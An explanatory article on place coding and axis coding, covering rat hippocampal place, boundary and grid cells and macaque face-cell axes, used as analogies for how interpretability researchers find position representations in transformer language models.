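# Place cells and axis coding as analogies for how neural networks represent position

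## How neural activity can represent a position

Place coding and axis coding are two ways a group of neurons can represent a continuous quantity, such as an animal's location in a room. In a place code, each neuron responds near one preferred location and stays nearly silent elsewhere. In an axis code, each neuron's response is a linear function of position along that neuron's preferred direction, so equal steps in that direction change the response by equal amounts. Researchers found place cells in the hippocampus of rats that were moving through physical space. The term "axis coding" comes from work on how the visual system responds to faces and objects, where the preferred directions lie in a space of visual features. Interpretability researchers, who study the internal workings of artificial neural networks, have since borrowed the name "place cell" and looked for both codes in language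 models. In that work, a position may be a square on a grid described in words or a word's distance from the start of its line.

*From Text to Space* (Martorell, 2025) had language models steer an agent across a 5×5 grid. Each prompt gives the squares of the agent and a goal, the model answers UP, DOWN, LEFT or RIGHT, and the next prompt gives the new state. Suppose the activity of some parts of the model depends on the agent's position. If each part represented one square, 25 would be needed to cover the grid. With the agent in column 4, row 2, only the part for that square would be active, and a step to the right would switch it off and its neighbour on. If the parts instead represented x and y, two would be enough. Their values would be 4 and 2, and the same step would raise the first to 5 and leave the second unchanged.

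Either list of activities is enough to identify the square. Real cases can also fall between the two. A part of the model might respond most strongly at one square and weakly at the squares around it, its activity might rise along a diagonal instead of along x or y, or it might respond along the whole border of the grid. One network could contain parts of all these kinds.

### Units, tuning curves and populations

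A *unit* is one neuron in a brain, or one coordinate of an artificial network's activation vector, which is the list of numbers the network computes at some stage for a given input. A unit's *tuning curve* is its average response as a function of the quantity being represented. *Neural tuning and representational geometry* (Kriegeskorte and Wei, 2021) gives a classic example from the work of Hubel and Wiesel, in which the firing of neurons in a cat's visual cortex follows a bell-shaped curve as the orientation of an edge changes. To measure a unit's tuning curve on the grid, an experimenter would put the agent on each of the 25 squares many times, vary the goal and the wording of the prompt, and average the unit's activation for each square. Because position on the grid has two dimensions, the result is a small map rather than a curve.

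A tuning curve shows a neuron's average response at each value of a variable, so it leaves out whatever else affected the response. Kriegeskorte and Wei therefore regard tuning curves as a useful first-order description, but warn against mistaking them for the mechanism, because a neuron's activity also depends on its context and on the rest of the network.

A single unit's activity is rarely enough to determine the value. A unit with a flat tuning curve carries no information about it. A neuron with a bell-shaped curve responds equally to two edges that tilt by the same angle to either side of its preferred orientation. On the grid, the x unit's activity narrows the position to five possible squares, while a silent one-square unit leaves 24. Other units remove the ambiguity. A set of tuning curves that together cover the range of the quantity defines a *population code*, and place codes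 and axis codes are both of this kind.

The activity of a whole population of *n* units at one moment can also be described as a point in an *n*-dimensional space. As the represented quantity varies, the point moves, and the curve or surface it traces is called a *manifold*. Two neurons with sinusoidal tuning to orientation, offset by 90 degrees, trace a circle. The x unit and the y unit from the grid put the 25 squares on a flat lattice in a plane. Twenty-five strict one-square units put them at 25 points that are equally far apart, so the distances can't be used to tell which squares are neighbours. Wider, overlapping responses would bring the points for neighbouring squares closer together.

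The units' tuning determines this geometry, but different tunings can produce the same geometry. For example, if two units respond to position along the grid's diagonals instead of along x and y, each unit has a different map. With the right scaling, though, the lattice is only rotated by 45 degrees, and all the distances in it stay the same.

### What a transformer's activations hold

Most of the artificial networks in this literature are transformers, the kind of network behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector. It passes these vectors through a stack of layers, then predicts the next token at each point in the text. A standard layer has two parts. Attention moves information between token positions, so the vector at the end of the prompt can receive the agent's column from an earlier token.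 A multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, then transforms the vector at each token position separately.

Neither part replaces the vector that it works on. Each computes an update and adds it. In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, and leaving out a rescaling step, layer ℓ computes

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

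where *h′* is the vector after attention has made its addition. The running vector *h*, one per token, is the *residual stream*. At any layer it equals the token's initial vector plus everything that the layers so far have added. Something that an early layer wrote about the agent's column therefore stays available to much later layers unless an addition in between cancels it. It also shares its few thousand numbers with everything else that the model keeps at that token, such as the identity of the word and the format that the answer should take.

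Inside an MLP, a nonlinear function acts on each coordinate separately, so the individual coordinates matter to the computation. In the residual stream, nothing singles them out. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) illustrate this with word vectors in *Toy Models of Superposition*. Multiplying all the vectors by an invertible matrix, and applying the inverse to the weights that come next, changes the coordinates entirely but leaves the model's output the same. They call a set of coordinates that the architecture does single out a privileged basis, and generally use the word "neuron" only for that case. Searching the residual stream one coordinate at a time may therefore miss an orderly code because the code doesn't line up with the coordinate axes.

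### Features and superposition

Many researchers therefore look for *features*, which are directions in activation space that stand for properties. A feature's strength on a given input is a weighted sum of the activations of many units. In the standard example, the step from the word vector for "queen" to the one for "king" runs roughly parallel to the step from "woman" to "man". Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026) point out in *How are linear representations learned?* that neuroscientists have a closely related idea, and call a concept's representation "abstract" when its direction stays the same across contexts. On the grid, the test would be whether the step from column 2 to column 3 points the same way in every row. In trained networks, such steps are seldom exactly parallel.

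A network may use more directions than it has dimensions, which is called *superposition*. Only *n* directions can be at right angles to one another in *n* dimensions, but a space with many dimensions has room for far more that are almost at right angles. Elhage and colleagues trained a tiny network to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 90 percent of the time, the network stored all five as the corners of a pentagon.

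Features interfere with each other when their directions are not perpendicular. *Math for AI safety* (2026) gives the example of five features whose directions point to the corners of a regular pentagon. When two neighbouring features are both active at strength 1, a readout along the first gives 1.31 instead of 1, because their directions are only 72 degrees apart and the readout includes part of the second. The error is tolerable as long as few features are active together.

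It is unsettled how much superposition occurs in large language models, and Barez and colleagues still class it as a hypothesis there. The usual evidence is that single units respond to several unrelated things, but this can have other causes. *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (2025) notes that features at exact right angles also produce mixed units if they do not line up with the coordinates. For example, the two diagonal units on the grid both respond to x and to y, even though x and y do not interfere with each other.

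A direction has a tuning curve for position, just as a unit does, and one can draw it by plotting the feature's strength at every square on the grid. A place code may therefore exist among the features even if no single unit responds at only one square.

### Probes, dictionaries and interventions

A *linear probe* is a linear model fitted to predict a quantity from a network's activations. For the grid, one would record the activations on many prompts, label each prompt with the agent's true column, and find the weighted sum of activations that comes closest to the label. If the probe predicts well on new prompts, a weighted sum of the activations can recover the column, but the network may never use this information. A flexible enough probe can also fit noise, so careful researchers fit a second probe to random labels and compare the two.

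A probe can predict position accurately without revealing how the positions are arranged. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) fitted a probe to Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku to predict how many characters had passed since the last line break. It reached an R² of 0.985, where 1 would be perfect prediction, but the average activations for successive counts lay along a twisting curve, not a straight line.

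A probe needs labels, so researchers can use it to find only what they thought to look for. A *sparse dictionary* is a separate model that needs no labels. It learns to rebuild the network's activations from a few active features at a time, drawn from a set that is usually much larger than the number of dimensions. Training penalises both reconstruction error and feature activity. A sparse autoencoder does this for one place in the network, while a crosscoder, in its basic form, learns one shared set of features for several layers. Researchers then examine which inputs activate each feature. If the reconstruction is good and a feature tracks position, the activations can be described in terms of that feature, though other descriptions may work equally well. Barez and colleagues report that often fewer than half of the features stay the same when training starts from a different random seed,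 and that larger dictionaries tend to split one feature into several narrower ones.

An *intervention* changes the activations to test whether behaviour changes as predicted. The experimenter may silence some units, remove a direction, or replace the part of the activity that seems to represent column 4 with its expected value for column 1, then observe which way the agent moves. If the prediction holds, the altered activity influences that behaviour under the conditions tested. It may not be the whole mechanism, and the intervention may also have disturbed other features.

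### Three questions to keep apart

A tuning curve describes how a single unit responds, whether the unit is a neuron, a coordinate of a vector or, given a dictionary, a feature. The terms "place cell" and "axis coding" both began as descriptions of how single units respond, and calling something in a network "place-like" primarily describes its tuning curve.

The activity of a neural population forms a shape called a manifold, which can be described by whether it is flat or curved, how many dimensions it takes up, and which positions lie close together on it. Populations with different tuning can share the same geometry, so you cannot tell how the individual units are tuned from the shape alone.

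Neither the tuning of neural activity nor its shape is enough to establish how a system uses that activity. Martorell found units in LLaMA-3.1-8B, a mid-sized open model from Meta, whose activity tracked the agent's position however the prompt described the grid. The model reached the goal in 62 percent of trials with those units silenced, compared with 59 percent when it was intact, so it could do without them. This does not show that the model ignored their activity in normal operation, because other units may carry the same information and compensate when these are silenced.

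## Place cells: neurons that fire at particular locations

Place cells are neurons in the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain's temporal lobe. By 1971 researchers had reported that rats with a damaged hippocampus did badly in mazes and took little notice of drastic changes around them. One possible explanation was that these rats had lost their cognitive map, the psychologist Edward Tolman's term for an animal's internal knowledge of how places are laid out. If the hippocampus held the map, some of its neurons should respond to the animal's location.

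### The first recordings

In *The hippocampus as a spatial map*, O'Keefe and Dostrovsky (1971) recorded from 76 units in the hippocampus and adjoining dentate gyrus of 23 rats. A small device on each rat's skull held up to eight fine electrodes, which they could lower separately to find active cells. The rat moved freely on a 24 by 36 cm platform, with a white curtain on three sides and a view of the laboratory on the fourth. They monitored each unit for at least 15 minutes while the rat walked, ate, groomed or slept. They also exposed the rat to clicks, whistles, moving lights, odours and touch.

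Eight units fired only, or most, when the rat was in one part of the platform and facing one way. Another 21 fired in relation to movements such as walking and sniffing, 14 seemed to fire in relation to arousal or attention, and two depended on what the rat appeared to expect. The experimenters found no clear stimulus or behaviour linked to the other 31, and 15 of these hardly fired at all.

The clearest of the eight was a unit in CA1, a subfield of the hippocampus. The experimenters moved the rat step by step around the platform and, at each stop, held it lightly but firmly by the shoulders for a few seconds. The unit fired strongly only around two neighbouring stops, and only while the rat was being held this way. A looser hold around the trunk had no effect. This unit therefore needed both the right location and the right touch. Four of the eight units needed some extra stimulus of this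 kind, so the first place cells did not all respond to location alone.

A cell that fires in one corner may only be responding to something the rat smells, hears or sees there. O'Keefe and Dostrovsky rotated the platform to test for smells and textures on its surface, turned off fans and other noisy equipment, and hid parts of the view. Most units kept their preference for a location through all of these changes. Darkness silenced the CA1 unit, but no object in view was large enough to stay on the same part of the rat's retina as the rat turned between the positions where the unit fired. Two other units lost their preference only after radical changes, such as the removal of the curtain, and by then the rats were exploring as if they were somewhere new. O'Keefe and Dostrovsky suspected that each cell relied on several cues and did not need any one of them, but they said they had not proved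 it.

O'Keefe followed this up in 1976 with recordings from rats that searched a maze for rewards. *Teaching Principles of Place Cells* (Sane, 2021) reviews the explanations he considered. Behaviour alone could not explain the firing, because a place unit often fired when the rat did something in one part of the maze but not when it did the same thing in another. Reward could not explain it either, since some units fired where the rat never found any. O'Keefe could not tell which senses were responsible, but later experimenters found place cells firing in blind rats, and in sighted rats in the dark, so vision is not essential. O'Keefe also described "displace" units, whose firing varied with the rat's movements and running speed wherever it was.

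In *Hippocampal Place Units in the Freely Moving Rat*, O'Keefe and Conway (1978) controlled the cues by putting a T-shaped maze inside black curtains with four cues around it: a dim light, a white card, a fan and a buzzer. Between trials they turned the maze and all four cues together relative to the room, and swapped the arms of the maze. A cell that followed the Earth's magnetic field or a sound from outside would have kept firing on the same side of the room, and a cell that followed the smell of one arm would have kept firing on that arm. All twelve cells they tested extensively instead fired at places determined by the four cues.

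They then removed cues. Some units depended on one or two of them, but others kept firing in their preferred place as long as any two of the four remained. A unit that fires in the same place with only the light and the card, and again with only the fan and the buzzer, can't be responding to any single cue. This is much better evidence that units respond to place than the 1971 recordings, although it comes from a handful of cells and usually one trial of each kind.

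Each spike lit a small lamp on the rat's head, and a camera on the ceiling kept its shutter open for the whole trial, so the photograph showed where the neuron had fired. In *Spatial firing patterns of hippocampal complex-spike cells in a fixed environment*, Muller, Kubie and Ranck (1987) tracked the rat's position by computer instead, and confirmed that many of these neurons fire rapidly only in a limited part of the apparatus.

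Estimates of how common place cells are depend on which cells are counted. The first recordings found eight among 76 units of every kind, including those that hardly fired. Thompson and Best (1990), in *Long-term stability of the place-field activity of single units*, put the share at over 90 percent, but they counted only spontaneously active pyramidal cells, the main output cells of the hippocampus. Some of the silent units in the first recordings may have been place cells with no preferred location on that small platform, because a place cell can stay almost silent for an hour in an environment where it has no preferred location.

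### Place fields and the decoding of position

The region where a place cell fires is its *place field*. To map it, an experimenter splits the floor into small squares and divides the number of spikes in each square by the time the rat spent there. Without this correction for time, a corner where the rat likes to rest would look like a place field. The difference in firing rate is often very large. A cell may fire more than 20 times a second inside its field and less than once a minute outside it.

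In small enclosures most place cells have one field, and in open ones they usually fire whichever way the rat is heading. On narrow tracks and in mazes with arms, many cells fire only when the rat runs in one direction. The firing rate also varies with running speed (O'Keefe, 2018, Nobel lecture slides), so a rate of 10 spikes a second does not correspond to a fixed distance from the centre of the field.

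Place cells, like the units in other population codes, identify a position only in combination. A cell's location in the brain does not help identify the position, because later recordings have not supported O'Keefe's early impression that neighbouring cells have neighbouring fields. In her Nobel lecture, May-Britt Moser (2018) explained that a few dozen place cells are enough for each place in the environment to have its own subset of cells that fire together, citing O'Keefe's 1976 recordings and Wilson and McNaughton (1993).

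An observer can turn such a combination into an estimate of position. Pettersen, Schøyen and colleagues, in *Learning place cells and remapping by decoding the cognitive map*, use a simple method, which they designed for training an artificial network but which works for any set of place-like responses. Let *r*ᵢ(*t*) be the firing rate of cell *i* at time *t*, and *x*(*t*) the animal's true position. The first step finds a centre μᵢ for each cell, and the second averages the centres, giving the cells that are firing fastest the most weight:

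$$\mu_i = \frac{\sum_t r_i(t)\,x(t)}{\sum_t r_i(t)}, \qquad \hat{x}(t) = \frac{\sum_i r_i(t)\,\mu_i}{\sum_i r_i(t)}$$

Suppose three cells have their centres at 20, 40 and 60 cm along a track and fire 2, 12 and 6 spikes in one short interval. The estimated position is (2×20 + 12×40 + 6×60)/20, or 44 cm. Because the estimate is an average, it can never lie beyond the outermost centres, so it is biased inward near the ends of the track. Averaging would also give a cell with two fields, at 10 and 90 cm, a centre near 50 cm, where it never fires.

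A decoder that uses the whole tuning curve avoids both problems. For each candidate position *x*, it asks how probable the observed spikes would be if the rat were there. If *f*ᵢ(*x*) is the average rate of cell *i* at *x*, and *n*ᵢ is the number of its spikes in a window of τ seconds, and if the cells fire independently and at random around their average rates, then

$$\log P(n \mid x) = \sum_i n_i \log f_i(x) \;-\; \tau \sum_i f_i(x) \;+\; \text{constant}$$

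Each spike is evidence for the positions where its cell usually fires fast. The subtracted sum counts against positions where more spikes would be expected, so the absence of spikes is also evidence. A spike from the cell with two fields now supports both 10 and 90 cm, and the activity of the other cells distinguishes between them. But the decoder assumes that cells fire independently, which real cells do not, and it needs tuning curves measured in the same environment.

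### Remapping

Place fields do not carry over reliably between environments. O'Keefe and Conway compared 34 units in the curtained maze and on a small platform elsewhere in the same room. Some had a field in both and some in only one. When a unit had a field in both, the field's location on the platform did not predict its location in the maze. The rats had never been rewarded or trained on the platform, so the fields there did not depend on reward or training.

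Points on a platform don't obviously correspond to points in a T-shaped maze, so later experimenters changed familiar surroundings in smaller steps and looked for a rule that would predict the new firing map from the old one. They call it *remapping* when different place cells fire, or when the same cells fire in different places or at different strengths.

In *rate remapping*, a place cell keeps firing in the same location, but its firing rate changes when the surroundings change. For example, a cell might fire at up to 20 spikes a second in the north-east corner of a square box, but reach only 5 there after the experimenter changes the colour of the walls. Its spikes still indicate that the rat is in that corner, but their rate also depends on the version of the box.

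If the rat goes into a very different room instead, the cell may fire near the south wall or not at all. Researchers call it *global remapping* when the whole population changes like this and the new maps are unrelated to the old ones. Two cells with neighbouring fields in the first room may have fields far apart in the second. In *partial remapping*, some cells change and the rest keep their fields. Pettersen and colleagues associate global remapping with a move to another arena or a major alteration, and the more limited kinds with milder changes, such as a new smell or colour.

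One can distinguish a change in firing rate from a change in location by correlating a cell's two firing maps square by square. Multiplying a map by a constant doesn't change the correlation, so the correlation stays high when only the peak rate has dropped. After global remapping, it is no higher than for maps from two cells picked at random. Rotation can make this test misleading. In O'Keefe and Conway's maze, the place fields turned with the four cues, so the maps from before and after would match poorly unless one first rotated them back into alignment.

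Place cells can depend as much on what an animal has learned as on what it senses. CA1 cells in rats remapped more when the rats learned to avoid a path where they had received a mild shock than when the same shock led to no lasting avoidance.

Because place cells remap, a label such as "the north-east cell" holds for only one environment. If the cells remap globally between two rooms, a decoder fitted in the first room gives meaningless positions in the second. Calling a unit in another system a place cell after testing it in a single environment therefore relies on only part of the analogy.

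### Boundary cells

Place fields change in a more orderly way when a box is resized than when the animal moves to a different room. In 1996 O'Keefe and Neil Burgess reported that place fields in resized boxes tended to stay in corresponding locations. A cell that fired in the north-east corner of a small box might still fire in the north-east corner of a larger one, and stretching the box could stretch the field. Place cells would behave this way if their input depended on the animal's distance from the walls.

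Burgess, O'Keefe and their colleagues modelled this by proposing *boundary cells*, each of which fires when an edge lies at a certain distance from the animal in a certain compass direction. Suppose a place cell adds up the input from two boundary cells, one for a wall 10 cm to the north and one for a wall 15 cm to the east, and fires only when both are active. Its field will be near the north-east corner. If the east wall moves outward, the field moves with it.

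The model also accounts for the second field that a place cell may gain when a wall is added to a familiar box. The new field is the same distance from the added wall as the old field is from the original one. A boundary cell that responds to a wall at that distance to the east, for example, would be active in both places.

When Burgess, O'Keefe and their colleagues published the model in 2000, its boundary cells were hypothetical. In 2008, two groups reported cells that respond to borders in recordings from the entorhinal cortex, which provides most of the input to the hippocampus. In 2009, Colin Lever and colleagues described boundary cells like those in the model in the subiculum, a region next to CA1. The confirmation is incomplete, because the model also requires some cells that respond to distant walls, and researchers have found few of these.

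A boundary cell that responds to a wall on the west side is active in a strip along the whole wall. In an empty box, its activity depends on x and hardly at all on y. If the strip fades gradually, a coarse map of the cell could look like the map of a unit whose rate falls steadily with x. Adding a wall in the middle of the box would distinguish the two, because only the boundary cell should gain a second strip.

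### Grid cells

Moser, Moser and McNaughton write that grid cells and border cells were discovered when investigators turned from the hippocampus to the entorhinal cortex. A grid cell, first described in 2005, fires at many locations in the same box, and these locations form a lattice of equilateral triangles across the floor. In the first report, the spacing between neighboring locations ranged from 39 to 73 cm across cells.

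This is a periodic code. It differs from a place code because each cell has many preferred locations, and from an axis code because the cell's rate rises and falls repeatedly as the rat walks in a straight line. When one grid cell spikes, the rat could be at any corner of that cell's lattice. Combining grid cells removes this ambiguity only if their spacings differ. On a straight track, for example, a pattern that repeats every 40 cm and another that repeats every 60 cm line up again only every 120 cm.

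The repetition also shapes the population's manifold, which *Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI* (Pezzulo, Nuzzi and colleagues, 2026) describes as a torus, the surface of a ring. In the smallest tile that repeats across the floor, leaving on one side is the same as entering on the opposite side. Joining one pair of opposite edges gives a cylinder, and joining the other pair gives the torus. As a rat walks straight ahead, the population's activity moves around this surface repeatedly while the rat's real position keeps changing.

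Pettersen and colleagues list evidence against the idea that place cells are built from grid cells with different spacings. In young rodents, place cells tend to mature before grid cells. Experimenters have abolished grid patterns by silencing place cells. When rats lose the medial entorhinal cortex, where many grid cells lie, some hippocampal cells keep their place fields, but these are nearly twice as broad and less stable. The entorhinal input seems to sharpen the place code without being strictly necessary for it. Because the operation also destroys border cells and other neurons there, we can't tell from it what grid cells alone contribute.

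### Do animals use place cells to find their way?

Experimenters can decode a rat's position from its place cells, but that alone doesn't show that the rat relies on them. If the hippocampus holds a cognitive map, as O'Keefe and Nadel proposed, damaging it should impair spatial learning in particular. Sane cites two confirmations of this prediction. In 1975 O'Keefe and colleagues found that cutting the fornix, a bundle of fibres that connects the hippocampus with other parts of the brain, selectively abolished rats' ability to learn places. In 1982 Richard Morris and colleagues found that rats with hippocampal lesions navigated poorly.

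These experiments show that spatial learning depends on the hippocampus, but they do not isolate the role of place cells. A hippocampal lesion also removes the movement-related units and the hippocampus's other contributions to memory. The rats without a medial entorhinal cortex provide slightly more direct evidence, because their place fields survived but were blurred. They were slow to learn a water maze after the experimenters rearranged it, but performed normally on other tasks that need the hippocampus, such as recognising that an object had moved. The less precise place code may explain this pattern, although the rats had also lost the spatial cells in the medial entorhinal cortex.

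Stimulation is a more specific test. Optogenetics, which Sane recommends for studying place cells in mice, lets an experimenter switch on genetically modified neurons with light. If the experimenter activates the cells for a feeding place while the mouse is somewhere else, and the mouse begins to act as if it were at the feeding place, then those cells influence its behaviour. The natural control is to activate the same number of cells whose fields are away from the feeding place, since stimulating any cells might disturb the animal.

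### Cells that respond to more than location

The idea that each place cell fires at one place is a good first approximation in small boxes, but it becomes less accurate in richer experiments. In larger environments, place cells often have several irregularly spaced fields. Pettersen and colleagues also found preliminary evidence that the centres of CA1 place fields in mice form clusters rather than being spread evenly.

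A place cell's firing does not always correspond to the animal's current location. While a rat runs, its place cells can fire in sequence for locations further along the path, and during rest they can fire in sequence for routes elsewhere. Pezzulo and colleagues report that researchers associate these sequences with planning and memory. During such a sequence, a decoder fitted to the rat's actual position would give the wrong location, but the apparent error may be information about a route.

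Place cell firing can also depend on factors other than location. A change of smell can cause remapping, and smell can help keep place fields stable when the animal cannot see. O'Keefe's 1976 recordings included "misplace" cells, which fired in a particular place but most strongly when the rat found something new there or failed to find something it expected. *Conjunctive encoding of exploratory intentions and spatial information in the hippocampus* describes a group of cells with place fields that appear only during exploratory behaviour. The position of objects, their novelty, head direction, changes of speed and reward-seeking could not explain the firing. A map of these cells' firing averaged over all behaviour would hide its dependence on exploration.

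The evidence is mixed on whether place cells encode goals. Some experimenters had found signs of goal locations in the firing of CA1 place cells, both inside and outside their place fields. *Insensitivity of Place Cells to the Value of Spatial Goals* tested whether the cells also reflect the value of a goal. Rats waited for a reward in unmarked goal zones and strongly preferred the more valuable zone, but their place cells were insensitive to the difference in value. Animals can evidently use information about a place that their place cells do not carry.

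In monkeys, the relevant location may be where the animal is looking. Rolls and Wirth, in *Spatial representations in the primate hippocampus*, describe "spatial view" neurons that respond to this location, with some influence from where the monkey stands. Their tuning is still local, but plotting it only against the monkey's own position would make it look weaker and broader than it is.

### Place-like firing for sound frequency

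Hippocampal cells may also represent quantities other than location. Pezzulo and colleagues describe an experiment in which a rat pressed a lever to start a tone whose pitch changed steadily, then had to release the lever when the pitch reached a target range. Some hippocampal and entorhinal neurons fired at particular frequencies as the pitch changed. These included cells that behave as place cells or grid cells when the animal moves through space. They had one or more preferred regions along the frequency axis, much as they have one or more fields on a floor. Other researchers have found hippocampal cells that fire at particular moments in an interval of time.

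One interpretation is that the hippocampus represents any continuous quantity that matters for the task, and that physical space is only the most familiar case. O'Keefe and Nadel had already extended their theory of spatial maps to language. They supposed that in humans one hemisphere builds spatial maps and the other builds semantic maps, which underlie the understanding and production of speech.

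O'Keefe and Krupic, in *Do hippocampal pyramidal cells respond to nonspatial stimuli?*, propose that a cell that seems to respond to a tone may actually be responding to the tone in a particular place. If an animal hears every tone in one spot, researchers can't distinguish a cell that fires for a certain tone only in that spot from one that fires for the tone anywhere. O'Keefe and Krupic reviewed earlier reports of responses to simple sensory stimuli and found that, in the studies that had tested whether the animal's location mattered, the responses almost always depended on it.

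The sound experiment still shows that hippocampal cells can divide up a range of frequencies, with each cell responding to a small part of it, since the pitch changed while the rat stayed at the lever. Repeating the task at two or more locations could test whether the cells keep their preferred frequencies when the lever is in another room. A cell whose preference doesn't depend on location should fire at the same pitch in each, while a cell that responds to a feature in a particular place should change its firing or fall silent.

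## Axis coding: neurons that follow a continuous quantity

Place cells respond near preferred values of a quantity, such as a location or the pitch of a tone. Other neurons change their firing rate steadily across a quantity's whole range. The best-studied examples respond to faces and lie in the macaque monkey's inferotemporal cortex, a part of the temporal lobe that supports object recognition. They cluster in small areas called face patches, which experimenters locate with brain scans before recording single cells with electrodes.

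### Preferred faces or preferred axes

Researchers often describe a face as a point in a *face space*, whose dimensions are features such as the width of the face or the height of the eyes. Similar faces lie close together in this space. *The Code for Facial Identity in the Primate Brain* (Chang and Tsao, 2017) compared two hypotheses about how a face cell responds to faces. In *example-based coding* (usually called exemplar-based coding), a cell has one preferred face, and its response falls with distance from that face in every direction. This is the counterpart of a place code, with a preferred face instead of a preferred location. In *axis coding*, the cell's response depends only on the face's position along one direction in the space.

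Some evidence favoured example-based coding. In AM, the face patch nearest the front of the inferotemporal cortex, some cells respond to only a few individuals, whichever way the head is facing. Researchers had also found cells in the human hippocampus that respond to one person's photograph, written name and voice.

Freiwald, Tsao and Livingstone (2009), in *A face feature space in the macaque temporal lobe*, had found signs of axis coding in another patch. They showed monkeys cartoon faces with 19 adjustable parameters, such as the distance between the eyes, and changed all of them at random every 117 milliseconds. Of 272 cells, 90 percent responded to at least one parameter. Sixty-two percent of the tuning curves peaked at one end of the parameter's range, and two thirds of these had their minimum at the other end. Some extremes went beyond any real face, with eyes that nearly merged or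 touched the edges of the face.

A ramp in firing rate along one feature does not rule out example-based coding. Suppose a place cell has its field at the east end of a room. Its rate rises as the rat walks east from the middle, so a plot of rate against east-west position looks like a ramp. The rate also falls when the rat leaves the field to the north or south, but the plot does not show this. A face cell that prefers an extreme face could produce the same kind of ramp.

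### The preferred-axis formula

She, Benna and colleagues (2024), in *Temporal multiplexing of perception and memory codes in IT cortex*, write the axis code as

$$r = \mathbf{c}\cdot\mathbf{f} + c_0$$

Here *r* is the cell's response to a face, for example in spikes per second, and **f** is a list of the face's features. The list **c** contains one weight per feature, and its direction in face space is the cell's preferred axis. The product **c**·**f** is the sum of each feature times its weight. The constant *c*₀ is the response when every feature is zero. If the features are differences from the average face, *c*₀ is the response to the average face.

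Suppose a cell has two weights, 3 and 4, and a constant of 10. A face with features (2, 1) produces 6 + 4 + 10 = 20 spikes a second, and a face with features (−2, 4) produces −6 + 16 + 10 = 20. The faces look different, but the step from one to the other is at right angles to the cell's preferred axis, so its response can't distinguish them. A cell that responded most to the first face would respond less to the second.

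All the steps that leave the response unchanged make up the cell's *null space*. With 50 features, the preferred axis is one dimension and the null space is the other 49.

A neuron can't fire fewer than zero spikes, so the formula can only hold over a limited range. A baseline rate well above zero extends this range, because the cell can signal values on both sides of the average. In *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* (2026), Karantzas, Franke and colleagues found many such neurons in V1 and V4, two visual areas that come before the inferotemporal cortex. One visual feature raised a neuron's rate above its baseline, another lowered it, and the rate varied roughly linearly between the two. They relied heavily on "digital twins", which are artificial networks trained to predict each neuron's responses. With these they tested 1.2 million images,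 far more than a monkey could view, but the responses to most of those images are predictions.

Responses can also curve along the preferred axis. When Chang and Tsao fitted the axis hypothesis to their cells, they passed **c**·**f** through an adjustable nonlinear function. A cell with a curved response still follows a single axis, but equal steps along that axis change its response by unequal amounts, so it meets the strict definition of an axis code only approximately.

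### Turning faces into numbers

Chang and Tsao started with frontal photographs of 200 people and marked 58 landmarks on each, such as points around the eyes and mouth. The landmark positions describe the *shape* of a face. They then warped each photograph until its landmarks matched the average positions. They called the remaining differences between the photographs, such as hair colour, *appearance*. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most, reduced shape and appearance to 25 numbers each. Each face was therefore a point in a 50-dimensional space, and they could turn any point in that space into a realistic picture.

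They drew 2,000 random faces from this space and showed each one three to five times, for 150 milliseconds at a time, while recording from 205 face cells in two monkeys. Of these cells, 99 were in AM and 106 were in the middle face patches.

To estimate a cell's preferred axis, they averaged the features of all the faces, giving more weight to faces that produced more spikes. The same weighted average gives the centre of a place field, with locations in place of faces. When the faces vary equally in all directions around the average face, the result for a cell that follows the formula points along **c**. But the calculation also finds an axis for a cell with a preferred face, pointing from the average face towards the preferred one.

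Responses rose steadily along the axes that Chang and Tsao found. Most cells in the middle patches depended more on shape, while most cells in AM depended more on appearance.

### The flatness test

The two hypotheses predict different responses to faces that differ only in directions at right angles to the estimated axis. A cell that uses axis coding should respond equally to these faces, so its tuning curve along those directions should be flat. A cell with a preferred face should have a bell-shaped curve, because moving away from that face in any direction lowers the response.

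Chang and Tsao measured these curves for the AM cells within the 25 appearance dimensions and found them almost flat. They left out shape because AM cells might not respond to it at all, which would also make the curves flat. Simulated cells with preferred faces, matched to the real cells for noise and for how rarely they responded, had clearly bell-shaped curves. Chang and Tsao also simulated cells whose response fell off more slowly at right angles to the axis than along it. Even when distance along the axis was weighted eight times as heavily, the simulated cells' curves were less flat than the real cells' curves.

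The AM cells that respond to only a few people also passed the test. Their response rose very steeply near one end of the axis, so only a few faces were far enough along it to produce many spikes. The faces that excite such a cell may not resemble each other, because they can differ greatly within the null space.

In a more demanding version, Chang and Tsao first estimated a cell's axis and then made 144 new faces for that cell while still recording from it. The faces formed a grid, with one side along the preferred axis and the other at right angles to it. Across 22 cells, the response varied only 8.5 percent as much at right angles to the axis as along it.

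They also fitted a model of each hypothesis to the neurons' responses to 1,900 faces and used them to predict the responses to 100 others. The axis model explained 57 percent of the variance, and the example-based model explained 42 percent. Because a neuron's response to the same face varies somewhat between viewings, even a perfect model could have explained only about 72 percent.

### Reconstructing faces from spikes

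If every cell follows the formula, the population's responses are a linear function of the face's features, so it should be possible to recover the features from the spikes. Chang and Tsao fitted a linear decoder to the responses to 1,999 faces, used it to estimate the 50 features of the remaining face, and repeated this for each face in turn. The pictures they generated from these estimates strongly resembled the faces the monkeys had seen. They picked the right face out of 40 about 75 percent of the time by comparing estimated with actual features, compared with 2.5 percent by chance.

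Rossion and Taubert (2017), in *Commentary: The Code for Facial Identity in the Primate Brain*, objected that the experiment had no null hypothesis. They argued that with 50 dimensions, a linear model might fit the cells even if it used a space built from pictures of round fruit. Chang and Tsao had not tested a fruit space, but they had tested another 50-dimensional space, built from the raw brightness of the pictures without matching the landmarks. It explained only 31 percent of the variance, so 50 arbitrary dimensions were not enough for a good fit.

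Rossion and Taubert also doubted that monkeys use these cells to recognise individuals. Monkeys need extensive training to tell faces apart in the laboratory, and destroying the cortex where most of these cells lie only slightly affects this ability. Rossion and Taubert compared the result to reconstructing spoken words from a monkey's auditory cortex, which would not show that the monkey understands language. This is a fair objection to calling the result the code for recognising individuals, but it does not affect the flatness test, which concerns how the cells respond and not how the monkey uses the responses.

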